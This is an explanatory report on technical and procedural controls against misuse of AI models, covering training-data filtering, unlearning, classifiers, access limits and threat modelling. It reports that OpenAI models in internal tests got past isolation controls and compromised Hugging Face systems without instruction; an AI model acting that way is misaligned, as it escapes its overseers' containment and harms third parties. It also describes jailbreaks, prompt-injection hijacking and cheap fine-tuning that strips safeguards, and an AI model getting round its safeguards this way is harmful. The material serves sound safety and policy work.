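# Building controls against misuse into AI components: how they work and where they fail

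## Where controls can sit in an AI component

An AI component is any part of an AI system that someone can build, supply or replace separately, such as a model, a filter, a tool interface or a chip. A control is a technical or procedural measure that prevents, limits or detects a use of the component. Misuse is deliberate use of a component to cause harm, against its developer's rules. Examples range from fraud and fake intimate images to cyberattacks and work on biological weapons. Controls against misuse are meant to make such uses hard while keeping the component useful to everyone else.

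It is difficult to prevent misuse while keeping a model useful, because much of what a capable model knows is dual-use, meaning useful for both legitimate and harmful purposes. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most capable models, gives the example of training data on pathogens in its *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025). This data lets a model assist with vaccine development, but it could also help someone modify a dangerous pathogen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with guidance from over 100 experts, records that several companies released models with additional safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons.

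### From training data to answer

The developer of a language model starts by collecting text, much of it from the internet, and cleaning it, which includes removing duplicates. This is the earliest place for a control, because the developer can also remove material it doesn't want the model to learn, such as documents about weapons development, before training starts.

The next stage is pretraining. The model is a network of simple processing units, and each connection between units has a strength, called a weight. A training program gives the network an enormous number of examples and has it predict how each text continues. When a prediction is wrong, the program adjusts the weights slightly. The learned weights make up the trained model, so anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run it. According to Bengio and colleagues, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or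 hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. A developer who has filtered the data badly therefore cannot quickly repeat pretraining. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda by scientists from several countries, counts pretraining data as a place to build in strong safeguards, but lists expense, error and slow feedback as drawbacks of experimenting there.

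Pretraining produces a base model, which has broad abilities but no consistent way of responding to requests. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset, turns it into an assistant. The developer trains the model on examples of good answers, or has people rate its answers and rewards the kind they prefer. The control at this stage is refusal training, in which the developer includes examples of the model declining harmful requests. The developer can also attempt "unlearning", extra training to suppress one body of knowledge, such as that about biological hazards.

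The weights are then loaded onto chips in a data centre and surrounded by a lot of ordinary software. Bengio and colleagues distinguish the model from the system for this reason. GPT-5 was a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, content processing and web access. A request to such a system passes through several more points where a control can sit.

The user usually signs in first, so the provider can check the user's identity before unlocking a sensitive capability. A classifier, a separate or attached model that scores text for harmful content, can then block the request before the main model starts work. While the model computes its answer, a small detector can read the network's intermediate numbers and flag patterns that tend to accompany harmful content. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can search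 that reasoning for signs of a harmful plan. Another classifier can score the answer as the model writes it and stop it partway through. Afterwards, the provider can search its logs for patterns that no single request would reveal and close the account responsible.

Controls can also sit in an AI agent's tool interface and in the underlying chips. An AI agent is a model with software that lets it use tools, such as a browser, a file system or a program that runs code, and pursue a goal over many steps. The tool interface can require a person's approval before the agent runs any code. Hardware mechanisms in the chips can verify that only authorised processes are running.

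*Position* (2026), a paper about censors using the same methods, compares how hard these controls are to change at three stages. Changing the pretraining filter requires access to the whole training pipeline, very large computing resources and high expertise. Changing the fine-tuning requires the weights and moderate to high resources. Changing the controls that operate while the model runs is easy and requires only access to the running system. A provider can therefore repair a faulty classifier without retraining the model, but anyone else who controls the running system can switch the classifier off just as easily. Knowledge missing from pretraining is harder to restore, although a user can still supply it in the request or through fine-tuning.

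### Misuse, hijacking and malfunction

A person who asks a model for help breaking into a hospital's network is misusing it. In a hijacking, a third party does the harm, usually through prompt injection. They hide instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page or an email, to divert it from its user's task. Because the user is innocent, checking their identity doesn't help, but limiting what the agent may do with its tools can help.

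In a malfunction, nobody intends the harm. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes such a case. During internal cybersecurity tests that OpenAI ran with reduced safeguards, its models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, although nobody had instructed them to target it.

The focus here is on misuse and hijacking. Malfunction raises separate questions about how models acquire goals and why they err, but some controls work against all three. For example, a sandbox, which is a closed environment with limited access to networks and files, contains damage whatever its cause.

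### Who holds the component after release

How controls work and where they fail depend almost entirely on whether a model is hosted or open-weight. A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, and users reach it over a network. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, run and change.

The provider of a hosted model can see the requests unless it has agreed not to look. If someone finds a way round a control, the provider can quickly fix it for every user. It can also close accounts, restrict a capability to certain customers, or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model loses these powers on release. People who download the weights don't get the classifiers, accounts and logs, which are part of the provider's system. They do get any controls built into the weights, but they can undo these by fine-tuning the model. Tamper resistance refers to how much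 effort that takes.

A developer who later finds a flaw can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. Sharing platforms can take a model down. Bengio and colleagues consider this a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, but a determined one will find a copy elsewhere. In *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), the British House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists "stronger safeguards for irreversible release" among regulatory gaps.

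Open release can still be the right choice. Researchers can examine an open-weight model closely, a small company can adapt it to a language the large developers neglect, and a hospital can run it without sending patient data to anyone. Bengio and colleagues think these benefits may well outweigh the added risk when a model is too weak to be dangerous.

Bengio and colleagues lay out seven levels of access, from models that outsiders cannot access to models whose weights, data and code are all free to use. At one intermediate level, customers can fine-tune a hosted model through the provider's interface. This changes how the model behaves, but the provider still holds the weights and can screen the customer's training data. An open-weight model can also be hosted on a server. OpenAI calls services that host and run AI models "inference providers", and organisations that serve models or applications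 to end users "deployers". Either may be a different company from the developer, and either can choose to put classifiers and account checks around a downloaded model. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) says that computing providers, developers, platforms and application makers each see different risks and control different safeguards.

If someone stole a hosted model's weights, it would become something like an open-weight model, except that nobody would have prepared it for release. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such theft.

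### What a control can offer

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give an answer its controls were meant to stop. New ones keep appearing. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in an update to the first *International AI Safety Report*, put the success rate of sophisticated attackers at around half when they had ten attempts. In *Preventing AI Misuse*, a survey for policymakers, Clifford finds none of the available methods wholly reliable.

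A control can increase the effort that misuse takes. *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*, by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, sets out a procedure for estimating how many attackers this would deter. A developer first runs red-teaming, which means authorised attempts to defeat a control in order to measure and improve it, and uses the results to estimate how much effort an evasion takes. The developer then models how many would-be attackers that much effort would put off. This reasoning is sound but limited, because the result depends on who the attackers are. A week of frustrating work may stop an impulsive amateur but hardly slow a funded group.

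The effort an attacker needs also depends on whether they can reuse a jailbreak. A universal jailbreak is a single strategy that works on most harmful questions in a domain. Someone planning a complicated crime needs answers to many questions, and if each one takes a new trick, the work adds up. With a universal jailbreak, the attacker only has to find one strategy, which anyone who receives a copy can use with almost no effort.

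Making every control as strict as possible would create too many false positives, which are harmless requests or answers that a control blocks or flags. Suppose a provider receives a million requests a day, of which a hundred are harmful, and its classifier wrongly blocks one in every hundred harmless requests. The provider will turn away about 10,000 harmless requests a day to stop at most a hundred harmful ones. Some of those 10,000 will come from nurses, chemistry students and security engineers, because their ordinary questions look most like the dangerous ones.

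Developers therefore combine several controls so that one can stop what another misses, a strategy called defence in depth. If refusal training fails on one harmful request in ten, a classifier misses one in ten, and the two kinds of failure are unrelated, both controls fail on one harmful request in a hundred. But the failures may well be related, because wording that disguises a request from the model may also disguise it from the classifier, especially if the classifier is a second copy of the same model.

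Layered controls can make up for a weak layer, but they can also hide it. SecureBio (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, tested OpenAI's model with and without its biological classifiers. An early version without them rarely refused one set of misuse questions, while every version with the full production safeguards refused them all. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that also refused them all. Testing only the complete product would have missed the early version's weakness.

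Layers can also follow one another in time. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring while the company uses a model internally, and protection against misuse once outsiders have access.

### Three ways of sorting the controls

There is no standard way to classify these controls. The Frontier Model Forum sorts them into five categories by what they do: limit the model's abilities, shape its behaviour, detect and interrupt bad use, restrict access, or help outsiders defend themselves. Bengio and colleagues use three groups, which roughly follow a model's life from development through use to its traces in the wider world. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 survey from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, covers five practices at three levels: the model, its deployment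 and its governance.

| Control | Frontier Model Forum | Bengio and colleagues | GovAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | Capability limitation | Developing safer models | Model |
| Refusal training | Behavioural alignment | Developing safer models | Model |
| Classifiers on requests and answers | Detection and intervention | Monitoring and control | Deployment |
| Limits on who gets access | Access control | Release strategy, outside the three groups | Deployment |
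| Monitoring through chips | – | Monitoring and control | – |
| Marks that identify AI-made content | – | Ecosystem monitoring | – |
| Testing before release | Separate assessment step | Risk management, outside the three groups | Governance |

A dash means that the scheme does not name the control. Some differences between the schemes come from their scope. GovAI looks only at extreme misuse by non-state actors, mainly with weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks, where a mark on AI-made images is of little use. Bengio and colleagues also cover malfunction. Other differences are matters of judgement. The Forum groups sandboxing with identity checks under access control, whereas Bengio and colleagues put it with monitoring. GovAI counts testing before release as an intervention because the results inform the conditions of release and the design of the other safeguards, although a test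 does not itself block anyone.

GovAI's division is the most practical of the three for someone deciding whether to publish a model's weights, because it separates model-level controls, which are included in the download, from deployment-level controls, which stay on the provider's computers.

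## Deciding what to prevent and which control fits

A developer has to decide which harms to prevent before it can choose among these controls. Threat modelling means working out who might misuse a component, how they would do it and what harm would follow. The Frontier Model Forum treats it as the basis for choosing and testing controls, because a misuser's skill and resources affect which controls they could bypass.

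### Describing the threat

*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidelines from the US standards agency NIST, recommends that developers write a threat profile for each kind of misuse before training a model. The profile covers the likely misuser, the harm, the chain of tasks leading to it, and how much the model would help with each task. Since the model doesn't exist yet, developers estimate its abilities from similar models already in use.

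Suppose the harm is a fraud in which criminals pose as a bank and persuade customers to transfer their savings. The criminals are probably a small group with plenty of time and little technical skill. They need contact details, a convincing message, someone to answer the victims' questions, and bank accounts to receive the money. A chat model can help with the message and the answers, but it can't supply the bank accounts.

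The developer then estimates what the model adds to the tools the criminals already have, which NIST calls the marginal risk. Criminals can already copy a real bank's letter, so one well-written message adds little. A model adds more by writing thousands of personalized messages, including in languages that none of them speak.

Finally, the developer asks who else needs the same capability. Banks send customers messages that closely resemble the fraudulent ones, and people who train bank staff write fake ones for practice. Refusing to write any message of this kind would inconvenience many honest users but barely hinder the criminals. A limit on how many messages one account can produce fits this threat better.

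The misuser's resources matter just as much when the harm is a biological attack. NIST separates states, which may have teams of scientists and specialised facilities, from non-state actors, such as an organised violent group with some funding, an individual with a doctorate or similar experience, and a lone actor or small group with little expertise. A model that explains basic laboratory work could help the lone actor a great deal but the trained scientist hardly at all. Refusals and classifiers may be enough to stop the lone actor, but a state might try to steal the model's weights, and the developer needs strong computer security to prevent that.

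The model may also be a minor part of the problem. NIST points out that serious harm often requires equipment, materials or a means of distribution, and that existing controls on dangerous materials may matter much more than anything a developer does to the model.

Marginal risk is a sensible measure, but if every developer releases a model slightly more capable than the last one, each can truthfully report a small marginal risk while the total risk keeps growing. A fixed limit on capability avoids this problem, though it can lead a developer to withhold something people can already get elsewhere. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) warns that controls on one company's model may become obsolete once others train equally capable models without any.

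All these estimates are rough. Developers often lack the expertise to imitate a serious attacker, and realistically rehearsing an attack could itself be dangerous or unethical. NIST therefore suggests a margin of safety that is larger when the harm is more severe or the estimate less certain.

### Writing the rules

A threat profile describes real-world events, but a model or classifier needs rules about requests and answers. The rule "Refuse questions about viruses" would block questions from patients and biology students. "Refuse anything that could contribute to a weapon" is too vague to apply, since school chemistry could contribute to one.

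A usable rule specifies the subject, the level of detail and the kind of help. For example, a rule might allow a model to explain how a virus spreads and how a vaccine works but forbid it to give laboratory instructions for making a dangerous virus spread more easily. The developer also needs examples just on either side of the line, because the people who label training data will otherwise draw it in different places. Developers can train classifiers from such written rules, but the Frontier Model Forum notes that a classifier may misinterpret them.

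The developer must also decide in advance whose instructions take priority when instructions conflict, and on which subjects no customer can change the rules. For example, a company that builds a medical service on a chat model may instruct it to discuss drug doses frankly, while the developer's general rules call for caution.

Sometimes the law settles what to forbid. EU bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual sexually explicit content start on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The second ban is hard for a developer to apply directly because a request for an image doesn't reveal whether the person shown has consented. The developer can instead refuse sexual images of any identifiable real person, which is broader than the ban but is a rule a classifier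 can apply.

### The same request for different purposes

Consent is one of many facts that a control can't observe, and the most important is the user's purpose. A control that works on content has only the request, the answer and whatever the user chooses to say about themselves.

Suppose someone asks a chat model for an essay on *Macbeth* at the level of an average 15-year-old, with a few typical mistakes. A teacher might want it for a marking exercise, or a pupil might want to hand it in as homework. Both can send the same words, and the pupil can easily add "I'm a teacher". If the model helps only people who explain themselves, it will refuse teachers who didn't think to explain and help pupils who lied.

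If honest users and misusers send the same text, a better classifier won't help, because any rule that depends only on the text will block the same share of both groups. The developer can only decide whether it is better to answer everyone or no one.

Blocking these requests for everyone is worthwhile if p × H is greater than (1 − p) × B, where p is the share of requests that come from misusers, H is the extra harm from helping one misuser, and B is the benefit of helping one honest user. If one request in a thousand comes from a misuser, H must be more than 999 times B. The harm from helping with a dishonest essay is far below that threshold, but the harm from helping someone start an epidemic could easily exceed it. It can therefore be reasonable to refuse a request even when almost everyone who makes it is honest. Because H counts only the extra harm, the case for refusing weakens if the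 misuser could easily find the same answer in a library.

Developers can look for evidence beyond the request itself. They can check a user's identity and learn, for example, that the person asking for the essay works at a school. But a teacher can sell essays too, so identity is only indirect evidence of purpose. Developers can also look at an account's behaviour over time, which helps when someone splits a harmful task into harmless-looking steps. However, the Frontier Model Forum warns that it is hard to define abusive patterns without flagging harmless research or intruding on users' privacy.

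Content rules work best where honest users and misusers ask for different things. Hardly any honest users need a working plan for attacking a named hospital's network, so a developer can forbid such plans without hindering many of them. General questions about how such attacks work come mostly from students and security staff, so a developer can usually allow them. The choice is harder when a small group of professionals needs dangerous detail. Limiting access to verified users may then work better than applying one rule to everybody.

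### What official guidance asks for

NIST's guidelines are voluntary and still a draft. NIST published the first draft in July 2024 and a second in January 2025, revised after comments from more than 70 experts. Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* records no further step after the consultation on the second draft closed in March 2025. NIST has since published other documents in the same series, including AI 800-3, on the statistics of testing language models.

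Under the second draft, a developer matches each risky capability to particular controls, weighs their benefits and drawbacks, and explains why they should be enough. NIST lists options that include filtering training data, limiting access, and releasing the model in stages. Some measures lie outside the model, such as working with scientists to improve the screening of DNA orders. NIST also advises developers not to rely on a control until they have evidence that it works.

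The EU's guidance has more legal weight. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) announced the final Code in July 2025 as a voluntary way for companies to comply with the AI Act. That version still appears to be current. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published in October, interprets the same numbered commitments.

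The Code's safety chapter, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, covers only the most advanced general-purpose models. Its drafters assumed it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. Signatories always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control over a model. They also look for other risks. For each risk, they write scenarios of how the harm could happen and estimate its probability and severity.

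The signatories then define measurable tiers of risk based on what a model can do, including at least one that their model hasn't reached. These tiers can provide the fixed limit that marginal risk lacks. If a risk is unacceptable after allowing for a safety margin, the signatory must reduce it before going ahead. Its controls must withstand jailbreaks and fine-tuning well enough for the way it plans to release the model.

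Under the safety chapter, signatories also send the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, a written specification of how the model should behave. The specification includes the model's principles, how it should prioritize different instructions, the topics it should refuse, and its system prompt, the instructions it receives before a conversation begins. In anything they publish, signatories may leave out details that would weaken a control.

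The AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that it sent its first formal requests on 24 August. But companies still have a lot of freedom. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that they test for biological risks in such different ways that their results are hard to compare. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that deciding what counts as safe and when to stop testing involves choices, and that companies don't have to disclose these decisions as choices. A threat profile is useful to an outsider only if it includes them.

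### Four components compared

Which control fits also depends on the component and on what the people using or running it have. Users of a hosted chat model have only an account, while anyone who downloads an open-weight model has its weights. An agent's operator, often a business, has the agent's settings and tools, even if the underlying model runs on another company's computers.

Controls are particularly hard to choose for specialised biology models, which learn from data such as DNA and protein sequences and which researchers use to predict or design biological molecules. According to the Frontier Model Forum, refusal and automated monitoring are common for language models but exist only in theory for biology tools. One reason is that dangerous outputs are hard to identify. A classifier can recognise a written request for a weapon, but even an expert may be unable to tell whether a newly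 designed protein is dangerous. Developers do often limit who can use biology tools, just as custodians of human genetic data already limit who can use that data.

Small specialised models also get the least official guidance. NIST acknowledges that people can misuse them but leaves them outside its guidelines, and the EU safety chapter covers only general-purpose models.

When an agent can send e-mails and make payments, much of the harm comes from its actions, and a control can limit those actions without identifying the user's purpose. A cap on payments restricts a thief and an honest customer alike. It also limits the damage if a prompt injection diverts the agent.

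| Component | Control | Can the holder remove it? | Cost to legitimate users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted chat model | Refusal training | No, though fine-tuning through the provider's interface can weaken it | Refusals of harmless questions that sound dangerous |
| | Classifiers | No | False positives, especially for scientists, and slower answers |
| | Identity checks and account monitoring | No | Less privacy, and barriers for people who can't easily prove who they are |
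| Open-weight language model | Data filtering | Partly, by supplying the missing knowledge | Weaker help with medicine, biology or security |
| | Refusal training | Yes, by fine-tuning | Needless refusals, unless the user retrains the model |
| | Separate classifier supplied with the model | Yes, by not running it | False positives and extra computing |
| Specialised biology model | Data filtering | Partly, if the weights are downloadable | Worse results for research on the organisms left out |
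| | Access for verified researchers only | No, while the model stays hosted | Delay, and possible exclusion of researchers without a well-known institution |
| | Refusal or screening of outputs | Not yet in use | Unknown |
| Agent with e-mail and payment tools | Human approval before sending or paying | Yes, if the holder is the operator | Interruptions and slower work |
| | Caps on payments and messages | Yes for the operator's own caps, no for a bank's | Extra steps for large payments or newsletters |
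| | Refusal training and classifiers in the underlying model | Only if the operator runs the model itself | Tasks that stop halfway after a false positive |

A developer who wants to release weights can first offer the model as a hosted service and watch how people use it, as NIST suggests, but researchers and small companies then have to wait for a copy they can run themselves. If none of the available controls is good enough, NIST advises changing or delaying the model's development. Companies that have signed the EU Code have committed not to release such a model until they reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

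## Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model

If a model doesn't know how to do something dangerous, even a successful jailbreak won't get a useful answer out of it. Developers can try to produce such a model by removing the dangerous material from the pretraining data, suppressing the knowledge after training, or confining it to a part of the network that they later erase.

### Filtering the training data

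To filter the data, a developer decides which subject the model shouldn't learn and collects example documents on it, along with harmless documents on related subjects. The developer uses these to train a small classifier, which then scores the documents in the pretraining data. The developer removes those that score above a threshold and trains the model on the rest. A lower threshold removes more dangerous material but also more useful science.

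Pretraining data can contain hundreds of millions of documents, so running even a small classifier on all of them takes a lot of computation. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reduced the computation with a two-stage filter. A simple program first searched every document for about 6,000 listed terms. Roughly nine in ten documents contained fewer than two of these terms and went straight into the training data. A classifier was then run on only the rest to identify which to remove. The filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

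The team trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (weights), and varied only the training data. They measured hazardous knowledge with multiple-choice questions about biology that is harmless in itself but relevant to biological weapons. The original questions were a poor test, because always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The team therefore discarded questions that other models could answer from the answer options alone.

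The best filtered models scored close to chance, while their general knowledge and common sense barely changed. *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post by EleutherAI, the research group that led the work, adds that the strictest filter slightly reduced general knowledge. That filter skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more listed terms.

The small loss is surprising because, according to *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025), more than half of what the filter flagged was harmless, though it caught 98% of the target documents. The loss may have stayed small partly because O'Brien's team replaced the removed documents with other scientific text.

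An experiment at Anthropic had a smaller effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) filtered material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from a model's training data. The model's score on a test of harmful knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed about a third of the model's advantage over chance. Its ordinary abilities did not drop significantly. But the unfiltered model scored so close to chance that the test left little room for a larger effect.

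The Anthropic team also found that an accurate classifier doesn't always make a good filter. The classifier that was most accurate on artificial test documents needed too much compute to run on everything, so they used it to double-check documents flagged by one that needed less. Filtering with this combination slightly increased the model's harmful knowledge, probably because the real pretraining documents differed too much from the artificial ones.

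Filtering whole documents also misses dangerous passages in documents about something else. GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, picked up some French from phrases scattered through the English pages it was trained on. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore filtered individual tokens, the words and parts of words that a model processes. They tried to remove medical knowledge, as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject, while preserving knowledge of biology.

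For the same loss of medical ability, filtering tokens reduced the model's ability in biology less than filtering documents did. After token filtering, the largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing, compared with about one-thirtieth for document filtering. Both methods had more effect on larger models. However, medicine is a broad field with its own vocabulary, and a narrow dangerous topic within biology may be harder to separate.

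### Unlearning after training

A developer may discover dangerous knowledge in a model only after pretraining. Unlearning, which tries to remove that knowledge from the trained model, is much cheaper than starting again. The developer needs some text on the unwanted subject and some on subjects the model should still know about. The simplest method adjusts the weights so that the model predicts the unwanted text less well, which is the reverse of ordinary training.

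Other methods change the numbers the network computes internally as it processes text. In representation misdirection, further training pushes these numbers towards a random pattern when the text is about the unwanted subject and keeps them close to their original values when it isn't. A related method, circuit breaking, pushes the numbers for text on the unwanted subject away from their original pattern.

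In ordinary use, unlearning can work as well as filtering. O'Brien's team found that circuit breaking gave slightly better results than filtering on multiple-choice questions and slightly worse results when the model couldn't compare the options. But fine-tuning quickly undid the circuit breaking. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) review outside researchers' attempts to undo such methods. They report that the best methods last for only several hundred steps of fine-tuning (rounds of adjustments to the weights) and that many fail within dozens.

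Even fine-tuning on harmless text can remove the safeguard. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on ordinary encyclopaedia articles, the hazardous knowledge suppressed by circuit breaking came back, but the filtered models gained none. A company that fine-tunes an "unlearned" model on its own documents could therefore accidentally restore the dangerous knowledge.

Unlearning is easier to undo than data filtering, probably because it leaves much of the knowledge in the weights and only disrupts the model's use of it. A little fine-tuning repairs the disruption, whereas someone who fine-tunes a model trained on filtered data has to teach it the subject.

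Suppression seems to last longer if it starts during pretraining. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) removed medical documents from the training data, then used some of them for reverse training at regular intervals throughout pretraining. In a model with about 1 billion parameters, restoring the lost performance on medical text took 20 times as much fine-tuning data as after filtering alone. That was still about 2 million tokens, roughly a ten-thousandth of the pretraining data. The reverse training also damaged the model's knowledge of biology somewhat more than filtering alone did.

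### Confining knowledge to removable weights

If a filter misses a document, the whole network can learn from it. Shilov and colleagues propose selective gradient masking, a method designed to tolerate such mistakes.

Before training, the developer reserves a small block of weights across the network for the unwanted subject. During training, the program calculates a gradient, which shows how to change each weight to improve the model's predictions. If the text is about the unwanted subject, the program sets the gradient to zero for every weight outside the block, so only the block learns from it. If the text is clearly harmless, the program switches the block off, and the rest of the network learns to work without it. Text with an uncertain label trains the whole network as usual. After training, the developer sets the weights in the block to zero.

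Because the dangerous knowledge stays in the network until that last step, one training run can produce both an unrestricted model, with the block intact, and a restricted one, with the block set to zero. Filtering would require two training runs. A provider could offer the unrestricted model to verified researchers and the restricted one to everyone else. A developer of open-weight models could publish only the restricted model, but would have to delete the original block or keep it secure.

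To test how well the method tolerates labelling mistakes, Shilov's team trained small models on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted subject, and deliberately left some of the Spanish unlabelled. In one run, the model saw 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After the team erased the block, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen about 1 million Spanish tokens. The labelled examples had already made the block specialise in Spanish, so the unlabelled Spanish text also mainly changed the weights in that block.

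The team then removed biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. Fine-tuning needed 92 million tokens of biology text to restore what the model had lost, as much as after strict filtering and seven times as much as after representation misdirection. With this method, the model also needed about 5% more computing to reach the same general performance.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to several subjects, with a separate removable module for each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. A provider can switch on any combination of the four modules, giving 16 possible configurations. One such model performed nearly as well as five separately filtered models and took a fifth of the compute to train.

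The modular method also worked better than filtering when half of the training data had no labels. On the subjects the team tried to remove, the modular model performed only as well as an ordinary model that had completed 60% of its training. Filtered models performed as well as an ordinary model that had completed 85%.

These results are encouraging, but the largest model had only 5 billion parameters, and the team doesn't know whether later fine-tuning, such as refusal training, would weaken the separation. Modules also can't cleanly separate abilities that overlap heavily. If attacking a network and defending it require the same skill, removing that skill to prevent attacks also removes the model's ability to help with defense.

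### Why the most durable safeguard can be cheap to undo

Filtering has held up unusually well against fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text about the unwanted subject, and the models still scored below the unfiltered one. Models with earlier safeguards could withstand less than a tenth as much fine-tuning. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) counts filtering among the most durable defences currently available but advises developers not to rely on it alone.

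However, that much fine-tuning is cheap. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) calculate that one such run would cost about 50 dollars in computing, and put the cost of reversing the safeguard at less than 100 dollars. Reversing it fully may cost more, because the filtered models hadn't fully caught up by the end of the run, but the extra cost of continuing is small. O'Brien's team acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning can almost certainly run thousands.

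Maiwald's team also tested filtering on protein models, which learn from protein sequences in much the same way as language models learn from text. Developers have already left some viral data out of the training of the biology models Evo 2, which models genomes, and ESM3-open, which models proteins. This substantially lowered ESM3-open's performance on viral proteins but had little effect on its performance on others. Another group fine-tuned Evo 2 and improved some of its weakened abilities, but without an unfiltered version for comparison, they couldn't tell how much of the lost ability they had recovered.

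Maiwald's team trained filtered and unfiltered models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Filtering lowered performance on viral proteins, especially in the larger models, but left performance on other proteins largely intact. On one prediction task, increasing model size improved the filtered models only about 36% as much as the unfiltered ones on viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins.

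Fine-tuning on the missing data then restored almost all of the lost performance, and the computing cost less than 80 dollars even for the largest model.

The two findings are consistent, because a safeguard can be much more durable than others and still be cheap to undo. If undoing one safeguard costs 50 cents and undoing another costs 50 dollars, the second is 100 times as durable, but almost anyone can still afford to undo it.

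Restoring the missing knowledge takes little training because fine-tuning starts from a nearly complete model. Most of pretraining goes into building general abilities, which a good filter preserves, so fine-tuning only has to add what was filtered out. In the protein study, models of every size recovered the knowledge with less than half a percent as much data as their pretraining had used.

These prices exclude the cost of obtaining suitable data. The research dataset and tests that O'Brien's team used cost over 200,000 dollars to make, and truly dangerous material could be much harder to assemble. EleutherAI therefore claims only that filtering resists tampering, and hopes that this is enough to stop people with little data. Most of the relevant protein data is public, so obtaining it is much less of an obstacle. Filtering may stop an amateur from restoring a language model's dangerous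 knowledge, but it offers much less protection for a protein model whose weights anyone can download. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that developers may also need to control access to the models or the data.

It is unclear whether filtering will be harder to undo in much larger models. In the protein study by Maiwald's team, undoing it took more fine-tuning in larger models, both in total and as a share of pretraining. Rathi and Radford found that the share fell as their language models grew. The results may differ because Rathi and Radford used more pretraining data for larger models, while Maiwald's team used the same amount for every size. Neither team tested a model close to the size of the leading ones.

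### Knowledge that the model gets another way

A user can still supply the missing knowledge in the prompt. O'Brien's team tested this with 1,000 questions based on summaries of scientific papers. The filtered models scored close to chance without the summaries, but did almost as well as the unfiltered model when the prompt included the relevant one. An agent that can search the web could find such material itself.

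Circuit breaking did prevent the models from using the summaries, so it can complement filtering. But when the team combined fine-tuning with the summaries, none of the safeguards worked, alone or together.

If a model can search for knowledge that was kept out of its training, the added risk depends on how hard that knowledge is to find and use. O'Brien's team point out that a person with a search tool could also look up the information without the model. That is true of a simple fact, but a novice may gain much more from a model that can interpret a difficult paper and apply it to the task. On the other hand, human experts search their own field better than outsiders do, so a model that lacks the background might also search badly. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models.

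A hosted model's ability to use information it is given can be an advantage, because the provider can keep dangerous details out of the weights and connect the model to a restricted database when a trusted researcher needs those details.

A model might also work out dangerous knowledge by combining facts from harmless documents that a filter correctly approved, much as a scientist reaches a new result from published work. Casper and colleagues list this as an open problem because no theory yet predicts which abilities will emerge from which data. The protein study is somewhat reassuring, because its models needed data from a particular family of viruses to become good at modelling that family and didn't readily generalise from others. But those models are small and specialised, so the result is weak evidence about a large language model that can reason through a problem over many steps.

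### The loss of useful knowledge

Most of the scores that barely moved in these experiments came from broad tests, which can miss damage to a small field. When Chen and colleagues set their filter too aggressively, the model's performance suffered most in chemistry and biology. Rathi and Radford's filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. They intended this, but it shows what people lose when a filter removes a subject they need. Virology is dual-use, so even a perfectly accurate filter would make a model less useful to virologists.

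Filtering also works poorly against harms that depend more on behaviour than on specialised knowledge. In earlier studies, removing toxic text sometimes made models easier to manipulate into producing it. O'Brien's team suggest that a model needs some familiarity with harmful behaviour to learn to avoid it, whereas precise scientific facts come from a few documents that a developer can remove. If so, filtering won't do much against fraud such as fake bank messages, because a model learns to write letters from more documents than a developer could remove.

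### The disappointing result in gpt-oss
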